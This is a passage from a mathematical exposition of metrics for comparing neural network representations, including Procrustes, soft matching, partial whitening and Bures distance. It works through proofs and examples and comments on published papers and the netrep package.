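The second line applies $T_{XY}^{-1}$ to both arguments, which leaves the distance unchanged because $T_{XY}^{-1}$ is an isometry. The last line holds because $T_{XY}^{-1}$ is one permitted way to align $X$ to $Y$, and the best alignment gives a distance no larger than that. Exchanging $X$ and $Y$ gives $h(Y,X)\ge h(X,Y)$, so the two are equal.

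For the triangle inequality, take a third network $Z$. Aligning $Y$ to $Z$ and then applying the alignment of $Z$ to $X$ gives a roundabout alignment of $Y$ to $X$:

$$\begin{aligned}
h(X,Y)&=g(X,\;YT_{XY})\\
&\le g(X,\;YT_{ZY}T_{XZ})&&\text{(group: the product is in }G)\\
&\le g(X,\;ZT_{XZ})+g(ZT_{XZ},\;YT_{ZY}T_{XZ})&&\text{(triangle inequality of }g)\\
&=g(X,\;ZT_{XZ})+g(Z,\;YT_{ZY})&&\text{(isometry)}\\
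&=h(X,Z)+h(Z,Y).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because the alignment through $Z$ may be worse than $T_{XY}$. The next line inserts $ZT_{XZ}$ as an intermediate point. In the line after that, $T_{XZ}$ right-multiplies both arguments of the second term, so it drops out because it preserves distances.

The proof also assumes that a best alignment exists. One does for the full orthogonal group and for every finite group, but may not for a group that lacks some limits of its own members. For example, plane rotations through a rational number of degrees form a group of isometries. This group excludes the rotation through $\sqrt2$ degrees but contains rotations arbitrarily close to it. Two representations that differ by that rotation can therefore have an infimum distance of zero without being equivalent under the group.

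### What fails without a group or without isometry

Suppose an analyst allows only rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, because similar networks might be expected to need only a small correction. These rotations are all isometries, and the set contains the inverse of each, so the distance is symmetric. But it violates the triangle inequality, because two 30-degree rotations combine into a 60-degree rotation, which is not in the set. Consider the plus sign $X$ from the previous section, a copy turned by 30 degrees and a copy turned by 60. The middle copy is at distance zero from both of the others, so the triangle inequality requires the outer two to be at distance zero from each other. They are still 30 degrees apart after the best permitted rotation, which leaves a distance of $2\cdot2\sin15^\circ\approx1.04$.

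Linear regression fails for a different reason. It allows any matrix $W$ and measures $\min_W\|X-YW\|_F$, or equivalently the share of variance explained,

$$R^2(X\text{ from }Y)=1-\min_W\frac{\|X-YW\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

Let $X=(u_1,u_2)$ have one neuron for each of the two orthonormal response patterns from the first section, and let $Y=(u_1,0)$ be a network whose second neuron never responds. Linear regression predicts $Y$ from $X$ perfectly, with $R^2=1$, by discarding the second neuron. In the other direction, every column of $YW$ is a multiple of $u_1$, so the regression cannot predict $u_2$. The squared error is 1 out of a total of 2, so $R^2=0.5$.

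Restricting $W$ to invertible matrices, which do form a group, does not help. The invertible matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,\varepsilon)$ shrinks the second neuron of $X$ almost to nothing and so brings $X$ as close to $Y$ as one likes. What is missing is the isometry property. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) proves the general version for language encoders, which are functions that turn text into vectors: a map of this kind can take one encoder onto another with no error only if the target's rank is no higher than the source's. (The printed counterexample attaches the zero distance to the wrong direction, but the theorem has it right.)

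Without isometry, the triangle inequality also fails. A third network $Z=(u_1,\,0.1u_2)$, whose second neuron responds weakly, gives a counterexample. Regression predicts $X$ from $Z$ with an error of 0 by multiplying the weak neuron by 10. Predicting $Z$ from $Y$ leaves an error of 0.1, but predicting $X$ from $Y$ leaves an error of 1, ten times the sum of the other two. The proof fails at the step that drops $T_{XZ}$ from both arguments, because the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ magnifies the error between $Z$ and $Y$ tenfold.

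Minimizing $\|XW-YW'\|_F$ over two invertible matrices makes the measure symmetric but useless, because shrinking both networks towards a single point brings every distance to zero. Isometries cannot shrink the networks, and the same paper shows that with them the measure is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

The asymmetry can be useful, though. The same paper treats the one-sided error as a measure of how closely one encoder can be turned into another, and uses it to order encoders, with the more informative ones able to reproduce the less informative. In its experiments, encoders that map onto each other well also tend to perform similarly on downstream tasks. Regression is the right tool for testing whether a linear readout of one layer can reproduce another, since a symmetric distance would hide the difference between the two directions, but it is the wrong tool for clustering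 or mapping a collection of networks. To get a metric that ignores invertible linear maps, an analyst can put the whitening into the feature map and then align with orthogonal matrices only.

### Choosing the group

A larger group has more alignments to try, so for a fixed feature map it can only lower the distance. The strictest of the standard choices permits only renumbering:

$$d_P(X,Y)=\min_{P}\|X-YP\|_F\quad\text{over permutation matrices }P.$$

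Permutation matrices are orthogonal, and products and inverses of permutations are permutations, so Proposition 1 applies. Williams and colleagues use the raw, uncentered activations here, so a difference in a neuron's baseline counts as a difference between the networks.

As in the Procrustes problem, expanding the square leaves $\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top YP]$ to maximize over permutation matrices $P$. This means picking one entry from each row and column of $X^\top Y$ so that their sum is as large as possible, which is the linear assignment problem. The number of permutations of 512 neurons has 1,167 digits, but the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm finds the best permutation in $O(N^3)$ steps. Computing $X^\top Y$ brings the total to $O(MN^2+N^3)$, the same order as for the Procrustes distance.

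The Procrustes distance between two networks can be zero when their one-to-one matching distance is not. For example, rotating the plus sign $X$ by 45 degrees gives a diagonal cross at Procrustes distance zero from $X$. For one-to-one matching, the best permutation leaves the neurons in their original order, with a trace of $2\sqrt2$, so the squared distance is $4+4-4\sqrt2\approx2.34$ and $d_P\approx1.53$. Each neuron in $X$ responds to only two of the four inputs, while each neuron in the rotated copy responds to all four. The choice of group depends on whether this difference matters for the scientific question.

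Image networks need a group between these extremes. A convolutional layer applies the same $c$ filters at each of $h\times w$ positions in the image, which gives one channel per filter. Flattening the resulting block into one row and allowing every orthogonal matrix removes too many differences between layers. For example, the flattened distance between a layer and a copy with its positions scrambled by one fixed rule is zero, because the scrambling only permutes columns. Williams and colleagues demonstrate this with images of handwritten digits.

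Their alternative allows any rotation or reflection $Q$ of the channels, the same at every position, together with circular shifts of the whole block along its height and width (rows or columns pushed off one edge reappear at the other). Shifts are included because circular convolution with a stride of 1 commutes with them, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A shift permutes positions, so the combined transformations are orthogonal, and they form a group.

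Finding the best shift means solving a Procrustes problem for each of the $hw$ possible shifts. In three layers of a pair of networks trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the best shifts were usually near zero. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the shifts out, which amounts to stacking all positions of all images as rows of one matrix with $Mhw$ rows and $c$ columns. The evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of networks, and since both were trained on the same kind of images, there was little reason to expect shifts between their layers. Leaving the shifts out makes the computation much faster. The last column below gives the approximate number of multiplications, ignoring constant factors, for 10,000 images and a layer of $16\times16$ positions and 256 channels.

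| Treatment of the layer | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened, any orthogonal matrix | $O(Mh^2w^2c^2+h^3w^3c^3)$ | 320 trillion |
| Channel rotations and spatial shifts | $O(Mh^2w^2c^2+hwc^3)$ | 43 trillion |
| Channel rotations only | $O(Mhwc^2+c^3)$ | 0.17 trillion |

### Matching neurons across different widths

One-to-one matching requires both networks to have the same number of neurons. PCA, one of the previous section's remedies for unequal widths, doesn't help here because it mixes the neurons being compared. Zero-padding gives a valid metric, but it counts all the activity of every surplus neuron toward the distance, so two networks would look very different if one contained each of the other's neurons twice.

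Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found a better extension by looking at the matrix the other way round. Instead of $M$ inputs as points in neuron space, they take each neuron as a point in $M$-dimensional space. Its coordinates are its tuning curve, that is, its responses to all the inputs. Matching two networks then means pairing up two clouds of points, and the squared matching distance is

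$$d_P(X,Y)^2=\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns of $X$ and $Y$. This has the form of a shipping problem. Each neuron of $X$ is a warehouse with one unit of goods, each neuron of $Y$ is a warehouse that needs one unit, and $\|x_i-y_j\|^2$ is the cost of sending a unit from $i$ to $j$. Warehouses may split their goods, so $P$ can be any non-negative matrix whose rows and columns sum to 1. Splitting never lowers the cost, however. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem the permutation matrices are exactly the corners of the set of shipping plans, and a linear cost always reaches its minimum at a corner.

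With unequal widths, splitting becomes necessary. Give each neuron of $X$ an amount $1/N_X$ and let each neuron of $Y$ require $1/N_Y$, so that supply and demand both total 1. The soft matching distance is

$$d_T(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where the rows of $P$ now sum to $1/N_X$ and the columns to $1/N_Y$. Suppose $X$ has the neurons $u_1,u_2$ and $Y$ has $u_1,u_1,u_2$. Half of $X$'s goods sit at $u_1$, where $Y$ needs two thirds. The missing sixth has to come from $u_2$, at a cost of $\|u_1-u_2\|^2=2$ per unit, so $d_T=\sqrt{2/6}\approx0.58$. If $Y$ had each neuron exactly twice, supply would match demand everywhere and the distance would be zero. Two networks are therefore equivalent when they have the same tuning curves in the same proportions. For equal widths $d_P=\sqrt N\,d_T$, so the new distance ranks pairs of a given width exactly as one-to-one matching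 does.

The soft matching distance satisfies the triangle inequality because it is a 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that weight must move to turn one probability distribution into another. Here, each distribution spreads its weight evenly over one network's tuning curves. Proposition 1 does not apply, since the shipping plans do not form a group: a plan that splits one neuron's weight among several generally has no inverse among the plans. A group of isometries is therefore sufficient for a metric but not necessary. Standard software computes the best plan in $O(n^3\log n)$ steps for networks of $n$ neurons, slightly slower than one-to-one matching.

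When every tuning curve has mean zero and length one, the inner product of two curves is their correlation, and the best plan $P$ also maximizes the soft matching correlation score $s_T=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j$. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets $P$ as a joint probability distribution, so $s_T$ is the expected correlation of a pair of neurons drawn from it. As before, taking a square root gives a metric, here $d_T=\sqrt{2(1-s_T)}$.

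Khosla and Williams contrast the soft matching score with semi-matching, which pairs each neuron of $X$ with its best partner in $Y$ and averages the correlations. Of the three small networks in the first section, the first has neuron $u_1$, the middle one has $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the last has $u_2$. Semi-matching scores each outer network at 1 against the middle one and at 0 against the other outer network. A wide network has a good partner for almost any neuron, so almost every network scores high against it. Soft matching gives the middle network a score of 0.5 with each of the others, because half of its neurons have no counterpart in the other network.

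### Do networks agree on their neurons?

Rotation-invariant scores such as Procrustes distance and CKA cannot distinguish networks with similar neurons from networks with only similar geometry. To test for similarity between neurons, Khosla and Williams applied a growing fraction of a random rotation $Q$ to one network's representation and tracked its soft matching score against another's. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotating them should make no systematic difference, but the score fell steadily as the rotation grew. This happened in both early and late layers for two copies of the image network ResNet20 with different random starting weights, for ResNet20 against a different architecture (VGG16), and for networks trained on different image sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

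The likely cause is the nonlinearity. The next layer can undo a change of axes, but a function such as the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative activations with zero, acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation applied before it can change the network's output. The results show that neurons agree more than chance would predict, though they are not identical, and they come from convolutional networks that classify small images.

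Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with human brain scans, using 1,000 pictures that each of four people had viewed three times. Linear regression from the networks to the brain gave similar scores to all combinations of network and visual pathway. Under the soft matching score, convolutional networks resembled the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, more than transformers did, and all four classifiers fitted that pathway better than the other two pathways. Khosla and Williams treat this agreement with expectation as evidence for the score, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows the true ranking independently. Each unit in such scans is a voxel that pools the activity of many neurons, so the comparison provides little information about single cells.

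A metric that is sensitive to individual neurons can give a poor score to two networks that represent the same features. This can happen under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a combination of neurons, because the two networks may use different combinations. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses the soft matching score to study this effect. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends optimal transport to match whole layers as well as the neurons within them.

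Soft matching also requires a match for every neuron, including those that carry only noise. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, relax this requirement by transporting only a fraction $s$ of the total mass and leaving the rest unmatched. In one simulation, they compared a reference population of 100 neurons with two candidates. Candidate A contained all 100 of the reference signals plus 60 noise neurons, while candidate B shared only 80 of the signals. Ordinary soft matching gave B the higher score (0.415 against 0.339), while the partial version gave A the higher score (0.715 against 0.645).

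Partial matching can violate the triangle inequality, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Set $s=\frac12$ in the three small networks. The middle network can match its $u_1$ neuron exactly to the first network and its $u_2$ neuron exactly to the last, so its distance from both is zero. But the first and last networks have no neurons in common, so the distance between them is positive. Kapoor and colleagues choose $s$ by looking for the bend in a plot of matching cost against the fraction left unmatched. In a test with populations of 120 and 190 neurons, 100 of them shared, this gave $s\approx0.47$, slightly below the true shared fraction of the larger population, 0.53.

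### How often the triangle inequality fails in practice

Williams and colleagues counted violations of the triangle inequality in two large collections. The first was 48 regions of the mouse brain from the Allen Brain Observatory, each represented by its responses to 1,600 frames of a film. The second was 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public database of network architectures. They used one minus the similarity as the distance, which they call the linear heuristic. They counted a pair as a violation if the distance between its two members was greater than the sum of their distances to at least one third item. They repeated the count for the brain regions with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs for each network and takes the rank correlation between two networks' lists.

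| Collection | Score | Pairs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | 1 − similarity | 17 of 1,128 | 1.5% |
| Brain regions | RSA, rank correlation | 14 of 1,128 | 1.2% |
| Image classifiers, first layer | 1 − similarity | 10,128 of 100,000 sampled | 10.1% |

The paper introduces the linear heuristic as a measure based on the mean canonical correlation, but Williams and colleagues computed the counts with their whitening parameter set to $\alpha=1$, which means no whitening. The similarity is then the Procrustes similarity, $\cos\theta$. The counts therefore show how often $1-\cos\theta$ fails, but not how often one minus the mean canonical correlation would.

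One minus the Procrustes similarity is half the *square* of the partial Procrustes distance, which is a metric. Any three distances that obey the triangle inequality can be drawn as a flat triangle, and the square of one side exceeds the sum of the other two squares exactly when the angle opposite it is obtuse. One minus the similarity therefore violates the triangle inequality for a pair of networks when some third network lies far enough between them to make that angle obtuse. This never happens when the three networks are roughly the same distance from one another.

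The size of the collection also matters. Each pair of brain regions has only 46 third members that could lie between them, while each pair of classifiers has up to 1,998. If 1 or 2 per cent of comparisons violate the triangle inequality in a small collection, the rate may therefore be different in a large one. Violations can also change the groups that a clustering algorithm finds.

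## Partial whitening, from Procrustes distance to canonical correlations

The Procrustes distance counts every difference in how strongly two networks respond. In the four-point example, the layers $X$ and $Y$ each form a plus sign, and they are 0.322 radians apart only because one arm of $Y$ is twice as long as its counterpart in $X$. A linear readout could undo this difference by halving one neuron's activation, so an analyst who cares only about what a linear readout can extract might want the distance to be zero. Invertible linear maps are not generally isometries, so Williams and colleagues remove their effect in the feature map and then align with rotations and reflections as before.

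### Whitening

Write a centered matrix as $X=USV^\top$. The columns of $U$ are response patterns across the inputs, each of length one and orthogonal to the rest. The columns of $V$ are directions in activation space, and the singular value $s_i$ measures how strongly the layer responds along direction $i$. Whitening divides each direction by its singular value:

$$\tilde X=X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}=USV^\top\,VS^{-1}V^\top=UV^\top.$$

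The multiplication rotates the point cloud to align its main directions with the axes, rescales it along each axis, and rotates it back. Afterwards $\tilde X^\top\tilde X=I$, so the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as white noise has equal power at every frequency. Statisticians call this version ZCA whitening. Other versions skip the final rotation, which doesn't affect a distance that ignores rotations.

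Now take a second layer $Z=XW$ with $W$ invertible. Its columns are mixtures of $X$'s columns and span the same space of response patterns, so $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Z$ are two orthonormal bases of one space. Let $Q=\tilde X^\top\tilde Z$. The matrix $\tilde X\tilde X^\top$ projects onto that space and leaves $\tilde Z$ unchanged, which gives

$$\tilde XQ=\tilde X\tilde X^\top\tilde Z=\tilde Z,\qquad Q^\top Q=\tilde Z^\top\tilde X\tilde X^\top\tilde Z=\tilde Z^\top\tilde Z=I.$$

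So $Q$ is orthogonal and maps one whitened layer exactly to the other. Whitening reduces any invertible linear map to a rotation or reflection, which the Procrustes alignment then removes. Centering also removes any constant shift.

### The 2021 feature map

Williams and colleagues blend whitened and unwhitened data with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$X^{\phi_\alpha}=CX\left(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top CX)^{-1/2}\right).$$

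For a centered $X$ the centering matrix $C$ drops out, and substituting the singular value decomposition shows what the formula does:

$$X^{\phi_\alpha}=USV^\top\,V\left(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)S^{-1}\right)V^\top=U\left(\alpha S+(1-\alpha)I\right)V^\top.$$

The patterns and directions stay the same, and each singular value $s$ becomes $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. The distance $\theta_\alpha$ is the angular Procrustes distance between the transformed matrices. By Proposition 2, it is a metric for every $\alpha$.

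At $\alpha=1$ the singular values do not change and $\theta_1=\theta$. At $\alpha=0$ they all become 1, so a layer of $N$ neurons has norm $\sqrt N$, and for two layers of equal width

$$\cos\theta_0(X,Y)=\frac{\|\tilde X^\top\tilde Y\|_*}{\sqrt N\sqrt N}=\frac1N\sum_i\rho_i,$$

the mean canonical correlation. The paper's *Supplementary Information* derives this from the CCA problem itself, which is to choose weights $W_X$ and $W_Y$ that maximize $\mathrm{Tr}[W_X^\top X^\top YW_Y]$ subject to $W_X^\top X^\top XW_X=W_Y^\top Y^\top YW_Y=I$. Substituting $H_X=(X^\top X)^{1/2}W_X$, and likewise for $Y$, makes $H_X$ and $H_Y$ orthogonal. The objective becomes $\mathrm{Tr}[\tilde X^\top\tilde YQ]$ with $Q=H_YH_X^\top$, which is the orthogonal Procrustes problem for whitened data. (Williams and colleagues use $\rho$ for the correlations already divided by $N$, and the supplement prints the conversion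 between the two conventions the wrong way round.)

For the two plus signs, the transformed singular values and distances are:

| $\alpha$ | Singular values of $X$ | Singular values of $Y$ | $\theta_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 1.21, 1.21 | 1.91, 1.21 | 0.223 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The two layers contain the same pair of response patterns, so after alignment $\theta_\alpha$ is the angle between their lists of singular values. As $\alpha$ falls, the longer arm of $Y$ has less effect on this angle. Stretching one direction still changes the distance for $0<\alpha<1$, but at $\alpha=0$ only the patterns matter and the distance is zero.

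### Weak directions and wide layers

Decreasing $\alpha$ can increase the distance between two networks. Suppose they share one strong response pattern with singular value 10, and each also has a weak neuron with singular value 0.01 that carries only noise, uncorrelated with the other network's responses. The Procrustes similarity is $100/100.0001$, which corresponds to an angle of 0.08 degrees. Full whitening shrinks the strong pattern tenfold and magnifies the weak neurons a hundredfold, so signal and noise end up the same size. The canonical correlations are then 1 and 0, their mean is 0.5, and the angle is 60 degrees.

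Real layers often have many such weak directions. Williams and colleagues note that the covariance is often ill-conditioned (its largest eigenvalue is much larger than its smallest) or singular, so some regularization is usually necessary.

Full whitening makes the distance uninformative when neurons outnumber inputs, as the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues implies. If both layers fill the $M-1$ dimensions available to centered responses, their whitened patterns are two bases of the same space, so every canonical correlation is 1 and $\theta_0=0$ whether the networks are trained or random.

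The failure begins before that point. Two $N$-dimensional subspaces of an $(M-1)$-dimensional space must share at least $2N-(M-1)$ dimensions. With 800 neurons and 1,000 inputs, at least 601 of the 800 canonical correlations equal 1, so the mean is at least 0.75 and the angle is at most about 41 degrees, however different the networks are.

The Python package netrep, which Williams (2022) released to compute these metrics, does not prevent this mistake. Its whitening function raises any eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ below $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$, so the calculation runs even when the inverse square root does not exist. With more neurons than inputs and $\alpha=0$, the code should therefore return a distance of about zero for almost any pair of representations, without an error message.

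### Two families that share a parameter

Regularized CCA has an older form, the canonical ridge, which Vinod introduced in 1976. The *Supplementary Information* links $\alpha$ to this form. It changes the constraint on the weights to $W_X^\top\left((1-\alpha)X^\top X+\alpha I\right)W_X=I$, which leads to the feature map

$$X^{\phi}=X\left((1-\alpha)X^\top X+\alpha I\right)^{-1/2},\qquad s\;\mapsto\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s^2+\alpha}}.$$

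Apart from a constant factor, which cancels in the angle, this turns $s$ into $s/\sqrt{s^2+\lambda}$ with penalty $\lambda=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The main text says that for $\alpha>0$ its values can be viewed as ridge-regularized canonical correlations and refers the reader to the supplement. But the main text's own formula, $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$, is a different function. The two agree at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ and diverge in between, as the values at $\alpha=0.5$ show:

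| Original $s$ | Main text, $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$ | Supplement (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.41 |

The main text's map is proportional to $s+\kappa$ with $\kappa=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Singular values far above $\kappa$ keep their proportions, as in the Procrustes distance, while those far below it become nearly equal, as in CCA. The ridge instead equalizes the strong directions, where $s^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and leaves the weak ones weak, because reading out a weak direction takes large weights, which the constraint penalizes. Unlike the ridge, the main text's map also jumps at zero. A direction with no activity stays at zero, but one with even faint activity rises to at least $1-\alpha$.

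The two worked examples show the consequences:

| Pair of networks | $\alpha=1$ | Main text, $\alpha=0.5$ | Ridge, $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plus signs | 18.4° | 12.8° | 4.1° | 0° |
| Shared signal, separate noise | 0.08° | 7.4° | 0.8° | 60° |

With the ridge, the plus signs are nearly equivalent and the noise barely changes the distance. With the main text's formula, the difference in arm length keeps most of its weight, and noise with a thousandth of the signal's amplitude multiplies the distance by about 90. The ridge is therefore better for protecting CCA from noisy weak directions. The main text's formula suits an analyst who believes weak directions carry real information.

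Kornblith and colleagues describe the same canonical ridge but sum the squares of the singular values of the cross-covariance, whereas the Procrustes similarity sums the singular values themselves. They point out that the regularized values are no longer correlations, so the sum needs a new normalization. With one choice of normalization, the score is the linear CKA of the ridge-whitened layers, and it approaches the ordinary linear CKA as the penalty grows. Increasing the ridge penalty therefore moves CCA toward the Procrustes similarity if we sum the singular values, or toward linear CKA if we sum their squares.

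### Units and the number of inputs

Setting $\alpha=0.5$ in the main text's formula has the same effect on the angle as adding exactly 1 to every singular value. Whether 1 is a lot depends on the unit in which the activations are recorded and on the number of inputs. The second dependence arises because the formula uses $X^\top CX$, a sum over inputs, without dividing by $M$, although Williams and colleagues call it the empirical covariance matrix. With similar inputs, singular values grow in proportion to $\sqrt M$. For the two plus signs at $\alpha=0.5$:

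| Change made to both layers | $\theta_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.223 |
| Activations 10 times larger | 0.308 |
| Activations 10 times smaller | 0.058 |
| Each input presented 25 times | 0.296 |
| Each input presented 2,500 times | 0.319 |

Every row would be 0.322 at $\alpha=1$ and 0 at $\alpha=0$. With 10,000 inputs, the distance at $\alpha=0.5$ is almost identical to the Procrustes distance. This complicates any experiment that varies the number of inputs while holding $\alpha$ at 0.5, as Williams and colleagues do in one of theirs. Under the printed formula, part of the change in the estimate would come from the metric itself moving closer to the Procrustes distance.

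At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the angle also depends on overall scale, unlike $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. At $\alpha=0.5$, multiplying every activation in $Y$ by 10 gives a copy 0.085 radians (4.9 degrees) from the original. The ridge formula has the same two problems, because the effect of a fixed $\lambda$ depends on its size relative to $s^2$.

The netrep code follows the printed formula. It takes the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ without dividing by $M$ and multiplies each direction by $\alpha+(1-\alpha)/\sqrt{\text{eigenvalue}}$. It then rescales the result so that the total variance matches that of the original data. This rescaling does not correct the angle for units, because it multiplies the whole matrix by one number, which cancels. It affects only the package's optional Euclidean score, where it restores each network's overall response strength.

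Dividing $X^\top X$ by $M$ removes the dependence on the number of inputs but not on the units. To remove both, an analyst can first divide each centered matrix by $\|X\|_F/\sqrt N$, so that its squared singular values average 1. A comment in the netrep code mentions a third remedy, which multiplies each direction by its eigenvalue to the power $-(1-\alpha)/2$ and so turns each singular value $s$ into $s^\alpha$. Multiplying all activations by $c$ then multiplies every transformed singular value by $c^\alpha$, which cancels in the angle. For the plus signs at $\alpha=0.5$, this third remedy gives 0.170 in every row of the table above. All three remedies treat each network separately, so the distance remains a metric.

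### Choosing alpha

The choice of $\alpha$ can change which of two networks is closer to a reference. We add a third orthonormal pattern, $u_3=\frac12(1,-1,-1,1)^\top$, to $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the first section. The reference network has two neurons, $4u_1$ and $u_2$. Network A has neurons $u_1$ and $u_2$, so it differs from the reference only in the strength of $u_1$. Network B has neurons $4u_1$ and $u_3$, so it keeps the reference's strengths but replaces the weaker pattern, $u_2$, with $u_3$.

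| Setting | Reference to A | Reference to B | Nearer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | 31° | 20° | B |
| Main text, $\alpha=0.5$ | 23° | 30° | A |
| Main text, $\alpha=0.5$, activations 10 times larger | 30° | 21° | B |
| Ridge, $\alpha=0.5$ | 9° | 49° | A |
| $\alpha=0$ | 0° | 60° | A |

Under the main text's formula, the answer changes at $\alpha\approx0.65$, or at $\alpha\approx0.16$ if all activations are ten times larger. Under the ridge formula, it changes at $\alpha\approx0.94$. A study that reports only "$\alpha=0.5$" therefore hasn't specified its distance, which also depends on the formula, the scaling of the activations and the number of inputs.

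Williams sets $\alpha=1$ as the package default and recommends starting there. This is sound advice because $\theta_1$ needs no matrix inverse, does not depend on units, and is not sensitive to faint noise. Full whitening is a poor default for wide layers. It makes sense when inputs far outnumber neurons, the weakest directions are known to carry signal, and the question is whether two layers contain the same linearly readable patterns.

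Held-out data can help detect a badly regularized comparison. The netrep package fits the whitening and alignment on one set of inputs and can compute the distance on another. With more neurons than inputs and $\alpha=0$, two unrelated networks have a distance near zero on the inputs used for fitting and a large one on new inputs. However, the $\alpha$ with the smallest held-out distance isn't necessarily the right one, because the distance measures something different at each $\alpha$. The plus signs involve no estimation error, and they still get closer as $\alpha$ falls because the metric ignores more differences.

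The ridge penalty can come from the task. *GULP* (2022) builds a distance from the predictions of ridge regressions fitted to each representation, so an analyst who plans to train linear readouts with a given penalty can use that penalty in the comparison. The paper shows that GULP and ridge CCA are the distance and the inner product in the same geometry. With a penalty of zero, GULP reduces to a form of CCA. In the paper's experiments, GULP had a roughly monotone relationship with CKA, but the two remained quite different.

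It is less clear how much published conclusions depend on $\alpha$. Williams and colleagues based their maps of brain regions and image classifiers on the unwhitened distance, $\theta_1$, and used $\alpha=0.5$ to study sample size. Rescaling the activations and recomputing those maps at several values of $\alpha$ would show whether the groups of similar regions depend on differences in response strength or on response patterns.

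## Procrustes distance as a Bures distance between similarity matrices

Most measures of representational similarity follow one of two strategies. The first, used by the Procrustes distance, aligns the neurons of two networks and measures the remaining difference. The second, used by CKA and RSA, summarizes each network by a matrix with one row and one column per input, such as the kernel matrix $K_X=XX^\top$, and compares the two matrices. Harvey and colleagues showed that the Procrustes distance fits both strategies, because the distance remaining after the best rotation of the neurons equals the Bures distance between the two kernel matrices, whose formula contains no rotation.

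### Fidelity and the Bures distance

A kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Every such matrix $K$ has exactly one positive semidefinite square root, $K^{1/2}$, which has the same eigenvectors as $K$ and the square roots of its eigenvalues. The fidelity of two kernels is

$$\mathcal F(K_X,K_Y)=\mathrm{Tr}\left[\left(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right].$$

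The Bures distance and the normalized Bures similarity (NBS) follow from it:

$$\mathcal B(K_X,K_Y)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}K_X+\mathrm{Tr}K_Y-2\mathcal F(K_X,K_Y)},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}(K_X,K_Y)=\frac{\mathcal F(K_X,K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}K_X\,\mathrm{Tr}K_Y}}.$$

If the kernels are single numbers $p$ and $q$, their fidelity is $\sqrt{pq}$ and their Bures distance is $|\sqrt p-\sqrt q|$. When two kernels share all their eigenvectors, the same formulas apply to each pair of corresponding eigenvalues. The Bures distance is therefore in units of activation, whereas the entries of a kernel are in squared units.

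*Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (2020) proposed NBS, alongside CKA, as a score for comparing networks. Williams and colleagues introduced their shape metrics a year later from a different starting point, and for some time nobody pointed out that NBS and the shape metrics were equivalent.

### The proof

The claim is that, for centered representations,

$$\mathcal B(K_X,K_Y)=d(X,Y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{NBS}(K_X,K_Y)=\cos\theta(X,Y).$$

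The formulas for $d$ and $\theta$ depend on $X$ and $Y$ only through $\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top X]=\mathrm{Tr}[XX^\top]=\mathrm{Tr}K_X$, the corresponding trace for $Y$, and the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance. We therefore only need to prove that $\mathcal F(K_X,K_Y)=\|X^\top Y\|_*$.

Write $X=USV^\top$, keeping only the directions with non-zero singular values, so that the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal. Then $K_X=US^2U^\top$ and $K_X^{1/2}=USU^\top$.

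Let $A=K_X^{1/2}Y$. Then $AA^\top=K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}$, which is the matrix inside the fidelity. The eigenvalues of $AA^\top$ are the squared singular values of $A$, so the trace of $(AA^\top)^{1/2}$ is the sum of the singular values of $A$, which is its nuclear norm. Hence $\mathcal F(K_X,K_Y)=\|K_X^{1/2}Y\|_*$.

Second, $X$ is its kernel's square root times a partial isometry. With $W=UV^\top$,

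$$K_X^{1/2}W=USU^\top UV^\top=USV^\top=X.$$

A partial isometry preserves lengths and angles within one subspace and sends everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero.

Third, $X^\top Y=W^\top K_X^{1/2}Y=W^\top A$. The columns of $A$ lie in the space that $U$ spans, where $W^\top$ preserves lengths and angles, so

$$(W^\top A)^\top(W^\top A)=A^\top UU^\top A=A^\top A.$$

The singular values of a matrix $M$ depend only on $M^\top M$, so $W^\top A$ and $A$ have the same singular values. Therefore $\|X^\top Y\|_*=\|K_X^{1/2}Y\|_*=\mathcal F(K_X,K_Y)$.

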